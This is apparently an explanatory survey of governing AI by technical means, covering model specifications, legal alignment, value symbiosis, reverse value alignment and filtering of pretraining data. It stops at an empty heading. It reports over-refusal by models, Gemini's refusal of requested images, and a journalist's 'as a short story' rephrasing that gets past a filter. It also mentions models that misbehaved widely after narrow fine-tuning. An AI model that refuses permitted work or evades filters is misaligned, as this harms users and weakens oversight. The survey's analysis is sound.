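# Governing AI by technical means: building ethical training and alignment into large models

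## What governing AI by technical means is, and where it acts in building a model

Governing AI by technical means is the attempt to make AI systems respect human values by changing the systems themselves. A developer can clean the data that a model learns from, train the model to decline certain requests, limit what it retains about individuals, and place checking software around the finished product. Laws, professional codes and company policies address people, who may not comply. Technical governance is like a hospital setting up its records system so that staff cannot open a stranger's file, rather than forbidding them to open it.

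The proposal concerns large models, which are neural networks that developers train on very large data sets and that people then use for many different tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little, and no programmer writes its rules of conduct line by line. Researchers use "alignment" to mean how well a system's behaviour fits the intentions or values that people want it to serve.

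The generality of these models is a major reason for working on the model itself. Teng, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Ethics and governance of general models*, point out that products which share a model inherit its faults along with its abilities. They report that by February 2022 more than 320 applications ran on GPT-3, an early language model from the American company OpenAI. A repair or a mistake made in the shared model can reach all of its applications at once.

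### Origins of the proposal

People worried about controlling intelligent machines long before large models existed. *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* (Sun and Wang, 2026) begins its short history with the three laws of robotics that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out in 1942. They forbade robots to harm people, required them to obey, and let them protect themselves only when this did not conflict with the first two laws. In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want. The paper credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014.

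Wiener illustrated the danger with Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants brooms to fetch water, forgets the spell that stops them, and floods the house. Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reads the story as a failure of understanding. Anyone who asks for water also means "not too much of it", but the brooms don't understand this unspoken part of the request. Xia argues that present-day systems go wrong in the same way because they understand too little of what people mean. A superintelligence that understood perfectly and pursued its own ends would be a separate problem.

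Asimov gave his fictional robots a few fixed laws. Yi and Xie noted in *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (2023) that these laws conflict with one another and can be misread, and that his stories centre on the resulting harm. After Asimov, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between writing a machine's values out as explicit rules and having the machine infer them from human behaviour and culture. Large models infer values mostly from examples and from ratings of their answers, though some developers now also write long documents describing intended conduct and train models on them.

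Chinese philosophers of technology treat this work as the main form that AI ethics takes in practice. Sun and Wang call value alignment through technical means the "dominant practical paradigm" of AI ethics governance, and Xia had used nearly the same words a year earlier. Neither paper counts projects or budgets, and all three writers have a reason to call the paradigm dominant because they argue for replacing it. Developers' practice is better evidence. Teng and colleagues found in 2022 that Google and OpenAI were already retraining finished models on small, selected data sets to improve their social and ethical behavior.

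In *分布式 AI治理* ("Distributed AI governance"), 江 (2025) makes a political argument for technical means. 江 argues that governments and summits have announced the same principles for ten years with little result. Regulators, in this account, understand a particular use of AI far less well than the organisations that run it. Companies and engineers have stronger incentives to develop the technology than officials have to govern it, and central rules take much longer to form than the technology takes to change. 江 therefore proposes many local communities that accept common rules, with technical safeguards as the basis of trust between members. Reputation, competition and the norms of technical communities would give companies reasons to join. A company that cares about none of these has little reason to do so. 江 does keep a central public authority for AI conduct that causes serious safety or ethical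 problems.

Gong Ke, a past president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, put the demand more concretely in his preface to WFEO-CEIT's *Safety and Global Governance of Generative AI Report* (2024). He asked for testable technical standards that embed ethical principles and legal provisions. He gave priority to tools such as ethical auditing and privacy computing, a set of methods for using data while limiting what anyone learns about the people in it.

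Teng and colleagues wanted ethics to enter even earlier. They considered the measures at the time scattered and lacking in theory, and recommended that developers try value sensitive design, an approach that brings human values into a technology's design from the start. In their view, people regulate the model by setting ethical limits for it, and the technology in turn regulates what people do.

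### Another field with almost the same name

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) uses the term differently, to mean technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. These include ways to verify where computer chips are, check what data a company trained on, give outside researchers access to a model, and recognise AI-generated content. Such tools can show where a rule is necessary, help officials choose between rules, or make a rule enforceable. The paper does not cover work that directly improves a model's safety.

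Suppose a company installs a filter that blocks answers about people's illnesses. The filter shapes what the system does, so it is technical governance in Sun and Wang's sense. A method that lets an inspector confirm that the filter runs on every request, without reading users' conversations, belongs to the field that Reuel and colleagues catalogue. The two kinds overlap, because the catalogue also lists models that resist harmful modification and methods that make a trained model forget data, both of which change the model itself. It includes such measures only where they support governance.

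They also warn against techno-solutionism, the reliance on technical fixes alone for problems that are partly about values. Such fixes can escape democratic oversight and create further problems. The warning applies more strongly to shaping models than to building tools for regulators, because a company can train a model without a regulator's involvement. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines AI governance broadly enough to cover both kinds of work, as the rules, practices and technologies that guide AI through its life cycle. But it sets apart some problems, including rights, legal duties and accountability, that nobody can resolve solely by modifying a single model.

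### One request, from raw data to running service

Developers build a large model in stages, and they can intervene at each one. A user might, for example, type the full name of a private person, such as a neighbour, and ask for that person's medical history.

Developers begin building a model by collecting web pages, forum posts, books and papers. Teng and colleagues note that such text can contain names, home addresses, telephone numbers and even medical details. At this stage, developers can use filtering software to delete or mask passages that tie an illness to a named individual. If the neighbour's diagnosis appears only in a forum post that the filter removes, the model is never trained on it. But the filter may miss a post saying that "Anna from number 12 is back on dialysis", which has no surname and doesn't look like a medical record. A model that lacks the fact can still make up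 a diagnosis, which may hurt the neighbour as much as a true one.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the model processes the collection and adjusts its parameters to predict missing or following text. In an example from Teng and colleagues, a model completes "bread and" with "jam" if the two words often occur together in its data. A name and a diagnosis can become linked in the same way, and Yi and Xie list the reproduction of memorised personal data among the risks of large models. Differential privacy is the measure that fits this stage. It sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. Developers apply it in training by capping the influence of each example and adding random noise. Under a strict limit, a single post about the neighbour leaves almost no trace in the parameters, but twenty posts by different people can leave more, because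 a limit on each post does not cover a fact that many posts repeat.

A pretrained model continues text, and post-training makes it behave like an assistant. Developers supply example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, or written principles. Post-training is called ethical fine-tuning when they choose this material to make the model's conduct fit stated values. In the neighbour's case, the examples would show an assistant declining to discuss a private person's health. The parameters may still hold the fact, and the training changes only how readily the model outputs it.

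Harmless requests can be hard to tell from harmful ones that look similar. A patient may ask about her own test results, a student may ask which illness a dead president concealed, and a nurse may ask about someone in her care. A model that declines all of these shows over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests. Yi and Xie contrast fine-tuning with "plug-in" methods, which leave all or most of the parameters unchanged, for example by putting an instruction before the user's question. Fine-tuning takes more computing power and data, but they judged in 2023 that it aligned models better.

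At deployment, the developer makes the model available to users and can add other components around it. One such component is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as permitted and not permitted. It can check the user's request before the main model receives it, and the draft answer before the user sees it. Either check could stop the neighbour's diagnosis even if every earlier measure had failed.

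Deployment also creates a new way for private information to leak. Many assistants can search the web or an organisation's files, so they may retrieve a patient's diagnosis while answering a question. Cleaning the training data and using differential privacy in training don't protect information retrieved this way, but access rules do. An assistant in a clinic, for example, should open only the files that the person asking may see. Developers can also limit who gets a model. Teng and colleagues record that OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps, from the smallest version to the largest, and reviewed every proposed use of early GPT-3.

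Developers keep retraining the model, replacing it or connecting it to new tools for as long as the service runs, and any of these changes can undo earlier safeguards. Suppose a journalist finds that asking for the neighbour's medical history "as a short story" gets an answer. The developer can update the filter to catch that phrasing, train the next version to refuse the request, or try to remove the data from the model. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, none of these repairs reaches the copies people already have.

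The practical reason for using several measures together is that removing the data leaves nothing to extract, but only measures at deployment can deal with facts from outside the model.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

Recall and the false positive rate measure how well a classifier works. Recall is the share of bad items it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of good items it wrongly flags.

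Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests in a day, and 50 of them seek a private person's medical details. A filter that stops 45 of the 50 has a recall of 90 per cent. If it also stops 199 of the 9,950 harmless requests, its false positive rate is 2 per cent. About four in five of the 244 requests it stops are then harmless, because bad requests are so rare that even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces more false positives than correct stops.

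Developers can make the filter stricter to catch more bad requests, but it will then usually stop more good ones too, and making it more lenient has the opposite effect. If they added a second filter of the same quality, and the two made their mistakes independently, together they would catch 99 per cent of the bad requests and wrongly stop about 4 per cent of the good ones. In practice the second filter may catch far fewer additional bad requests than this, because a clever phrasing that gets past one filter is likely to get past a similar one.

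### What the proposal has to deliver

Yi and Xie give a formula for alignment that shows how much has to be in place before anyone can call a model aligned. For a model M that responds to inputs x with answers y, the degree of alignment is

f(M) = E[ P(v₁ | y) + P(v₂ | y) + … ]

Each v is a stated value, such as harmlessness or fairness; P(v | y) is the probability that the answer y satisfies that value; and E is the average over inputs and answers. Because human answers also fall short of the maximum, a model is sufficiently aligned under this definition when, on average, the gaps between its scores and those of human answers add up to less than a small number ε.

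The formula needs a list of values, so someone must be able to state them. Yi and Xie report more than 80 published guidelines on AI ethics. They find the broad ones too vague to direct engineers and the technical ones too narrow, and some principles conflict. For instance, full transparency about a system can make it easier to attack. Xia's more fundamental objection is that societies disagree and change their minds, and that nobody has written down much of what people expect of one another, such as how far to stand from a stranger in a lift. The neighbour's case is easier, though even there the exceptions to medical confidentiality take some effort to state.

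Training must then instil the values. Sun and Wang doubt that it can, because machine learning adjusts a system's output to a given goal and produces no new understanding of values beyond that goal. Developers can partly avoid this objection, since the neighbour needs the model to decline, whether or not it understands the values. But they must still ensure that it declines reliably, especially when it gets requests that nobody thought of during training.

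Personal data must stay protected throughout, including after it is first collected. Yi and Xie note that models may also reproduce sensitive information from their exchanges with users.

People must be able to test the result, but nobody observes P(v | y) directly. A person or another model has to judge each answer, and that judge also makes mistakes.

A model's good conduct must also last through further training. Sun and Wang open their paper with a 2025 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned apparently well-aligned models on a narrow coding task, and the models then misbehaved in areas far beyond coding.

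If the neighbour's diagnosis gets out despite the filter, someone must still answer for the harm and compensate the neighbour. Teng and colleagues warn that leaving the model's provider as the only judge of which uses are ethical concentrates power, which weakens the review and raises the risk for users. In *The Alignment of AI Ethics Governance and AI Rule of Law*, Wang, of Tongji University in Shanghai, argues that value alignment cannot be complete within ethics alone and must be joined with law. Wang proposes tolerating some error at the design stage, combining ethical and legal supervision once a system is in use, and keeping liability proportionate when something goes wrong.

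## Choosing the values and writing them down

A developer who wants a model to keep a neighbour's medical history private has to write more than "respect privacy". The text must also cover a patient who asks about her own results and a nurse who asks about someone in her care, because the people who prepare the training need to know what a good answer is in each case. Developers record these decisions in a model specification, a document that describes how they want a model to behave and which considerations take priority.

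OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why even a capable model needs more written guidance than a goal like "be helpful and safe". OpenAI accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics, but intelligence can't settle how much privacy to give up for how much helpfulness. If the short goal were the only rule, the model would decide for itself which content to refuse, and people would have nothing definite to argue about. A model also sees little beyond the current conversation, so it usually can't tell whether someone asking about a woman is her daughter or her stalker.

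Someone therefore has to supply the content. The company that builds the model currently supplies most of it, and researchers have proposed the public and existing law as other sources.

### The developer's own specification

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* put the February 2025 edition at 63 pages, and the company has revised the text several times since. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), OpenAI regrouped the guidance under five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support human agency, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company says that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose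 and act for themselves, and that care includes following the relevant social and professional norms.

OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and that intent can go beyond the literal wording of a request. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a person comparing job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption clear and lets the person correct it.

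OpenAI has also written its own interests into its *Model Spec*. The October 2025 edition lists three goals: to deploy models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI acknowledges that these goals can conflict and says they are not instructions to the model. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it does not want a model to pursue that goal on its own initiative.

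Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, calls its specification a constitution. It published one in May 2023 and a new one, of about 23,000 words, in January 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares OpenAI's revision to this approach, in which written principles guide the model and show outsiders which values the company chose. OpenAI has said it wrote its own document mainly for people, including its employees, users and policymakers. The difference between the two companies' documents may be shrinking, since Infobae reports that OpenAI is exploring training methods that would teach models the five values and the document's specific principles.

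A company can change its own text faster than most legislatures could change a law. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record new principles for agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, in September 2025. Guidance on users with signs of delusions or mania followed in October, and principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December. Publishing the text also lets users check whether a strange answer is a fault or something the company intended.

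The weakness is that OpenAI's own employees choose the values. Dozens of them have contributed text, anyone in the company can propose changes, and a group from several departments approves the result. The company was pleasantly surprised by how often real consensus is possible once people write the trade-offs down precisely. But these people chose to work for the same firm, so their agreement is weak evidence that its users would agree.

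### How a ranking settles a conflict

A specification with many principles needs a way to choose between them. OpenAI uses a "chain of command", which gives every policy and instruction a level of authority. Since September 2025 the levels have been, from highest to lowest, root, system, developer, user and guideline. "Developer" here means a business or programmer who builds an application on OpenAI's model. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority, in spirit as well as letter.

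The resulting rules are either hard rules or defaults. Hard rules, at the root and system levels, are ones that neither developers nor users can override. Most are prohibitions on conduct such as helping someone make a bomb, which could contribute to a catastrophe or to direct physical harm. Defaults apply until someone asks for something else. The model can also depart from a guideline about tone when the context suggests it, but it can depart from a user-level default such as truthfulness only when explicitly instructed. If a user asks the model to "roast" him with insults, it should generally comply, because the policy against abuse is a lower-level default.

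Suppose an employee tells an agent to free half the space on a full shared drive by tonight. Deleting old project folders would take a few minutes but may be impossible to undo. Two of OpenAI's principles conflict here, because the agent should complete the task quickly and effectively but also control side effects.

Infobae reports that the October 2026 revision puts control of side effects at the user level and gives clearer guidance on authorisation. The employee could therefore permit the deletion, but setting a deadline does not do so. OpenAI's guidance for weighing the two principles favours reversible steps, actions in proportion to the goal, and fewer bad surprises. Under this guidance, the agent should compress the folders or move them to cheaper storage, then report what it did. If that frees too little space, it should ask before deleting anything.

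The right action depends on the instructions. If the employee had written "delete everything from before 2020, we have backups", that explicit instruction would allow the agent to delete the files. If the firm that built the agent had told it never to remove accounting records, the agent would keep those folders, because a developer's instruction outranks a user's. If the drive held the settings of a hospital's ventilators and someone wanted them erased to harm patients, a hard rule would forbid it, and neither the employee nor the firm could lift that rule.

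In each variation the outcome depends more on who gave an instruction and how clearly than on which value matters most, which limits what a ranking can do. Two principles at the same level can still conflict when nobody has given a relevant instruction, and then the model has to weigh them. OpenAI supplies lists of considerations for such cases, and short examples of good and bad answers. In one example a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer is a plan, and the bad one begins by asking the user to justify the venture ethically. The example settles a point readers could dispute, since someone who cared most about public health might have reversed the labels.

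Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who compared the new edition with its predecessor line by line, doubts that the latest examples do as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of them have "overdetermined answers". Several considerations already favor the same answer, so neither the model nor the reader learns from the example what OpenAI wants in a difficult case. He otherwise finds the new text close to the old one, which he thought solid. His earlier piece, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, described a previous edition as a chain of command plus one set of rules for safety and another for performance.

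No text can cover every case. OpenAI compares its document to a written constitution, which needs rulings and clarifications as new cases arise. It reports that some revisions began when staff found passages that reasonable readers could interpret differently. In 2025, Anthropic published a stress test of model specifications, which found that language models differ in character. Such differences are likely wherever a specification leaves a choice open, although training can also produce them.

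### Asking the public

If a company's staff are too narrow a group, the company can ask more people. Anthropic has tested this in Collective Constitutional AI, a project to align a language model with public input. OpenAI credits its collective alignment programme with several improvements in the September 2025 edition. The company also collects comments through feedback forms and reads published criticism.

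In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) mention other projects that gather preferences from demographically varied groups, draw principles from public deliberation, or infer the principles behind users' feedback. They leave open how far developers will adopt these methods in large-scale products.

Public input can bring out objections that nobody in the company thought of, and it gives some say to people who will live with the result. But a developer learns little unless it asks about cases where people are likely to disagree. Almost everyone will agree that an assistant should respect medical privacy, but participants are more likely to disagree about how it should respond to a journalist who asks whether a candidate for president is hiding an illness.

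A consultation that mirrors the population perfectly can also give little weight to the people a rule matters to most. If 1,000 people were consulted on a rule that matters most to people with an illness affecting one person in 200, about five participants would have the illness, and the other 995 could outvote them without ever having thought about the illness. Organisers can invite more people from the affected group, but then they have decided whose opinion should count for more, which the consultation was supposed to help with.

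The company also selects the questions, turns the answers into text and decides which suggestions to adopt. Public input of this kind is closer to consultation than to voting. A developer that ignores the result risks nothing worse than some bad publicity.

### Taking the values from law

Law already contains answers to many of these questions, and in a democracy the public has had some part in making it. Kolt and colleagues propose "legal alignment", which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. They distinguish it from regulation. A regulator might fine a company whose model commits fraud, whereas legal alignment would mean training the model not to make fraudulent statements.

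Kolt and colleagues divide the field into three research directions. The most direct uses the content of law as the standard for an AI system's conduct, as if the system were a person bound by it. A system that markets a product would make no fraudulent claims, and one that builds a website would respect copyright, whether or not those laws apply to AI. They find some support for the idea in recent Californian and New York statutes, which refer to conduct by AI models that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

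To make a model follow the law, its designer must choose which areas of law it follows, how it interprets them, how certain compliance has to be, and what enforces it. Choosing the jurisdiction is harder. A user asking about a neighbour may be in Brazil, the server in Ireland and the neighbour in Canada, and it is unclear whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues suggest using location data and regularly updated databases of local law as technical aids. Some legal concepts, such as criminal intent, may not suit a machine.

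The neighbour's case shows another difficulty with the "as if human" test. Her doctor has a duty of medical confidentiality, but in many places an acquaintance who read about her dialysis on a forum can repeat it without breaching that duty. The designer has to decide whether the model should act like the doctor or the acquaintance, and cannot get the answer from confidentiality law.

A second approach is to use methods of legal reasoning for cases that the rules don't cover. A model could compare a new request with earlier decisions, as a court compares a case with precedents, or follow the conventions that determine which sources judges may consult when a text is ambiguous. Suppose a specification protects "medical records" and a user asks what a neighbour's public fitness log reveals about her heart. A narrow reading of the term would exclude the log, but a reading based on the rule's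 purpose would include it, because answering would cause the same exposure that the rule was meant to prevent. Kolt and colleagues judge that AI systems cannot yet do the moral reasoning that some of these methods require.

The remaining direction uses legal concepts as a model for trustworthy systems. Lawyers have long dealt with representatives who may be tempted to serve themselves, and the law often requires them to put the client's interests ahead of their own commission. A designer could apply that duty to an assistant that recommends products. OpenAI has made a similar commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. A duty borrowed from law would be more detailed than such a promise, but users could not enforce it any more easily unless a legislature also imposed it on the company.

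The main argument for law is its legitimacy. At their best, legislatures and courts work in public, under rules that a community accepts, and private companies do not. The argument depends on the quality of the institutions. Where the state has made it a crime to criticise the government, a model that follows local law would help silence people. Kolt and colleagues therefore refer to rules from legitimate institutions, but someone has to judge which institutions qualify, and for a commercial model the developer will probably do so.

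Even good law permits much that people would not want from an assistant, such as flattery or needless cruelty. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" for this reason and expect it to complement other approaches. A developer could reasonably use law to set the minimum and its own specification for the rest, with public input on questions that the law does not address and people disagree about.

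### Rules for millions of people

A private company still writes the final text for millions of users who did not elect it, whatever sources it draws on. Kolt and colleagues complain that the choice of principles is often opaque and gets too little public scrutiny. OpenAI replies that it tries to decide as little as possible. It says that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It therefore sets few hard rules and many defaults that people can change.

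The reply is fairly convincing when a request affects only the user. A man who asks for insults harms nobody else, so a company has little reason to overrule him. The reply is much less convincing when a request affects a third person. The neighbour never agreed to the terms of service, and a default that protects her privacy is of little use if the person who wants her diagnosis can switch it off. To protect her, the company has to set a rule that users cannot switch off, which means making a moral decision for both people. Giving so much weight to users' freedom is also a moral position, as the tobacco example shows.

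Disagreement between cultures makes choosing values harder. Xia argues that a single ethics for machines may strengthen whatever values already dominate, often those of white middle-class men in the West. Sun and Wang warn that encoding uniform values can magnify small differences between people. They cite Google's Gemini image generator, which refused to produce pictures of white people even when users explicitly asked for them. The case fits their warning, though users noticed the fault at once.

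Developers have responded with customisation. Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, conceded in 2025 that no single set of standards would please everyone. OpenAI has since removed most of its detailed style guidance, because the right way to answer varies with language, culture and the individual. Infobae notes that the company kept some firmer standards. The model should approach questions objectively, and it may adopt a particular viewpoint when someone explicitly asks, but it should not do so because it thinks the person wants to hear it.

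Letting users customise a model works well for its manner and reasonably well for its viewpoint, but it cannot settle disputes about what people owe one another. If people in one culture see a grandmother's cancer as family business and people in another see it as hers alone, her grandson should not be able to choose a setting that determines whether the model helps him read her hospital letters. The developer has to choose one of these views or find a rule that people in both cultures could accept, perhaps one that requires the grandmother's consent.

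### Value symbiosis

Some philosophers object to the idea of passing values from people to machines. Xia's point about unwritten expectations also applies to practical skill. A carer shows patience in the way she moves, and she adjusts to small signals from the person she is helping. Rating a model's answers is a poor way to teach it that kind of skill.

Even a machine with all the relevant knowledge would need to recognise which parts mattered. Xia illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room, where it sits on a wagon with a bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon and the bomb explodes. Its successor can work out the consequences of its actions, but is still considering irrelevant ones, such as any effect on the colour of the room, when the bomb goes off. A third robot runs out of time while sorting the relevant consequences from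 the irrelevant ones.

Following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Xia thinks that people escape this trap because they have bodies and needs, which make only some facts matter to them. A machine would likewise need a vulnerable physical body that it must work to maintain. It would then form its own values, which might be hostile to people. Xia proposes "value symbiosis" as a way to live with such machines. Under its principles of mutual benefit and mutual recognition, each side would gain from the other's flourishing and accept that the other has worth in itself.

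Xia suggests that machines could occupy different environments from people, preferring sandy deserts while people keep the sunny plains, and that each side could depend on the other for something it cannot produce, such as electricity or data processing. The recognition would need some shared experience of the world, so Xia wants machines to be capable of empathy.

A strength of the argument is that it does not treat values as a finished list that an engineer can copy. OpenAI concedes part of this point when it writes that not everything important about conduct will reduce to explicit rules. Its side-effects guidance is meant to address a problem like that of Dennett's first robot, but it works only if the model can tell which side effects matter.

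The proposed remedy is weaker because designers would still have to decide what machines should want and be able to do, which is the task value symbiosis was supposed to replace. They would have to make the machines prefer deserts, give them empathy and keep them dependent on human electricity. If designers could reliably produce a preference for deserts, they could presumably also produce one for leaving medical records alone. Without that ability, nothing would secure the mutual benefit.

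Xia recognises some of the danger. Solving the problem of common sense would require riskier machines, and addressing that risk might create another, which Xia calls an "innovation-risk spiral". Xia declines to judge between alignment and symbiosis because they assume different technologies. Alignment is therefore the relevant approach for the models companies sell today, and Xia's criticism is most useful as a warning about what a written specification will miss.

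### Reverse value alignment

Sun and Wang worry about "reverse value alignment", which they define as a shift in which people begin to adjust their values to AI. They describe three stages, none of which requires a machine to plan it. At first a system only appears to share human values, and people trust it because they can't inspect how it decides. Companies may encourage this trust by advertising a product as ethical without having checked that it is. In the second stage, people come to depend on the system and let it influence their moral judgement. Sun and Wang suggest that users already phrase their questions to suit the machine and so begin to think in its terms. In the last stage, which they call reverse colonisation, people favour whatever a computer can calculate and neglect the rest.

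The idea draws attention to a model's effect on its users over years, which a specification can easily leave out. In October 2025 OpenAI added a related section that discourages isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant, and human agency is one of the five values in its 2026 text. If Sun and Wang are right, public consultation is also less independent than it looks, because participants who have used a model for years may repeat its defaults to the company as their own opinions.

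Sun and Wang's argument is conceptual, and they present no measurements of their own to show whether people are adopting a machine's values. They cite a study that found no significant difference between participants' moral attitudes to deception by AI and to deception by humans, but that result concerns how people judge deceit, so it does not show that anyone has adopted a machine's values. The fact that people reword their questions for a model does not show this either. People also learned to type odd phrases into search engines, and they may have kept their moral opinions while doing it. A better test would be to follow regular users and a comparable group of non-users for several years and check whether the users' judgements moved towards the model's answers.

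Sun and Wang's remedy is to treat humans and AI as two subjects in balance. They want AI to have a recognised standing in dialogue with people, a body to learn through, and a limited life. They accept that present systems are at most "quasi-subjects" and that the equality exists only as an idea. Their most concrete proposals are a function that gradually reduces a model's performance until it stops working, and caps on its abilities, its use of computing power and data, and its influence on society.

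The caps on abilities and influence could reduce dependence, if someone could define and enforce them. A fixed lifespan would probably reduce it less. Companies already retire models for their own reasons. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users move to a successor that the same company has trained towards the same specification, so the influence continues.

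Giving AI a standing of its own is also dangerous in practice. Sun and Wang want to include AI in the chain of social responsibility, where it could face supervision and even sanctions. But a model has no money to compensate anyone it harms, and a company that could blame its model would have less reason to write careful rules for it. Their scheme also treats AI as a subject alongside people, yet people decide how long it lives and what it may do, so the balance between the two is hard to find. These limits can be defended more simply as safety measures, without claiming that AI is a subject.

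## Selecting and filtering the training data

A written specification affects a model only after developers train the model on material that reflects it. Most training data is pretraining text that people wrote for other purposes, and developers can edit this text before training. The simplest method is to delete documents. Developers can also rewrite harmful passages, attach warning labels to them, or add texts that show good conduct.

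The main reason to filter data before pretraining is that a model rarely loses what it learns during pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a clever prompt or some retraining can bring out an ability that post-training has only suppressed.

### From keyword list to human check

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered about 410 million documents. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 130 years without sleep. Developers therefore run checks that need little computing power on every document and save more demanding ones for documents that look suspicious.

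The check that takes the least computation is a list of banned websites, which *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes as an efficient first safeguard. Such a list misses harmful posts on ordinary forums and discards the harmless pages of banned sites.

A keyword filter searches the text itself. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove biological information that might help someone build a weapon. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers on relevant topics, and kept 6,178 of the terms. The filter set aside every document that contained at least two of these terms and let the other 92 per cent through.

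In tests the list flagged 98 per cent of the relevant documents (its recall). Only 58 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant (its precision), and this fell to 44 per cent when the test included ordinary web pages. The list contained terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so a harmless page about flu jabs could easily trigger it. Keywords also miss anything expressed in other words. A list of medical terms would catch a post saying that a neighbour is on dialysis, but not one saying that she is "back on the machine".

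A classifier next assesses the documents flagged by the keywords. O'Brien and colleagues trained a small language model on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate how likely a text was to contain the unwanted biology. Such a model can learn to tell a vaccine leaflet from a laboratory protocol. The whole procedure added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training, partly because the classifier did not have to process most of the collection.

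A classifier does badly on texts unlike its training examples. The labelled examples of dangerous biology were nearly all scientific papers, so the team had a language model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles. They also set a very low threshold, removing a document if any part of it scored above about 1 per cent. This threshold still can't catch a document that the keyword pass has already let through.

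People can then read a sample. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reviewed examples at every level of harmfulness to find recurring problems before deciding how to rewrite the examples. Spot checks are good at finding harmless documents among those removed, because such documents are common there, but bad at finding dangerous documents among those kept. If one in 10,000 of the kept documents is dangerous, a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them has about a 90 per cent chance of finding none.

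Reviewers also disagree about what to remove. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students agreed on 85 per cent of them, but most sentences were easy to keep, so they would often have agreed by chance. They scored 0.46 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

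### Removing dangerous knowledge

To test such a pipeline, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). One model learned from the unfiltered collection. For a strictly filtered model, the team deleted every document that the keyword list flagged, between 8 and 9 per cent of the total. For a more mildly filtered model, they used the classifier to recheck flagged documents in the last stage of pretraining. The team replaced the deleted text so that all the models trained on the same amount.

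They then gave the models multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. They left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The unfiltered model got 43 per cent right and the filtered ones about 35 per cent; guessing would give 25 per cent. In a harder version, which did not show the options side by side, the unfiltered model scored 36 per cent and the filtered ones between 24 and 27 per cent, roughly chance. The filtered models' average scores on general knowledge and common sense stayed within two percentage points of the unfiltered model's.

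The unfiltered model did not perform at expert level either, so there was only a modest amount of knowledge to remove. A more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from related science. Rathi and Radford provide some evidence about the effect of model size. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models this small are too weak to show dangerous abilities.

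Rathi and Radford also compared deleting whole documents with hiding single tokens. A classifier marks the medical tokens in a text, and the model either reads them without learning to predict them or sees a placeholder instead. For the same loss of medical ability, hiding tokens preserved more of the model's ability in biology than deleting documents, since a long article no longer has to be deleted because of one paragraph.

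Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. A model trained on document-filtered data did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions. The trend with size is encouraging, but the models Rathi and Radford trained were all far smaller than the largest commercial ones.

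Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further biology questions, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. An assistant that searches the web can find such passages by itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with the same search tool could read the passage directly, which limits how much the model adds. But a model may still explain a paper that the reader could not follow.

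This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could train the model without the dangerous biology and let only vetted researchers connect it to a database containing that material. A company that publishes the parameters can't control what people connect to the model, but O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering made the missing knowledge much harder to restore by retraining.

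### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

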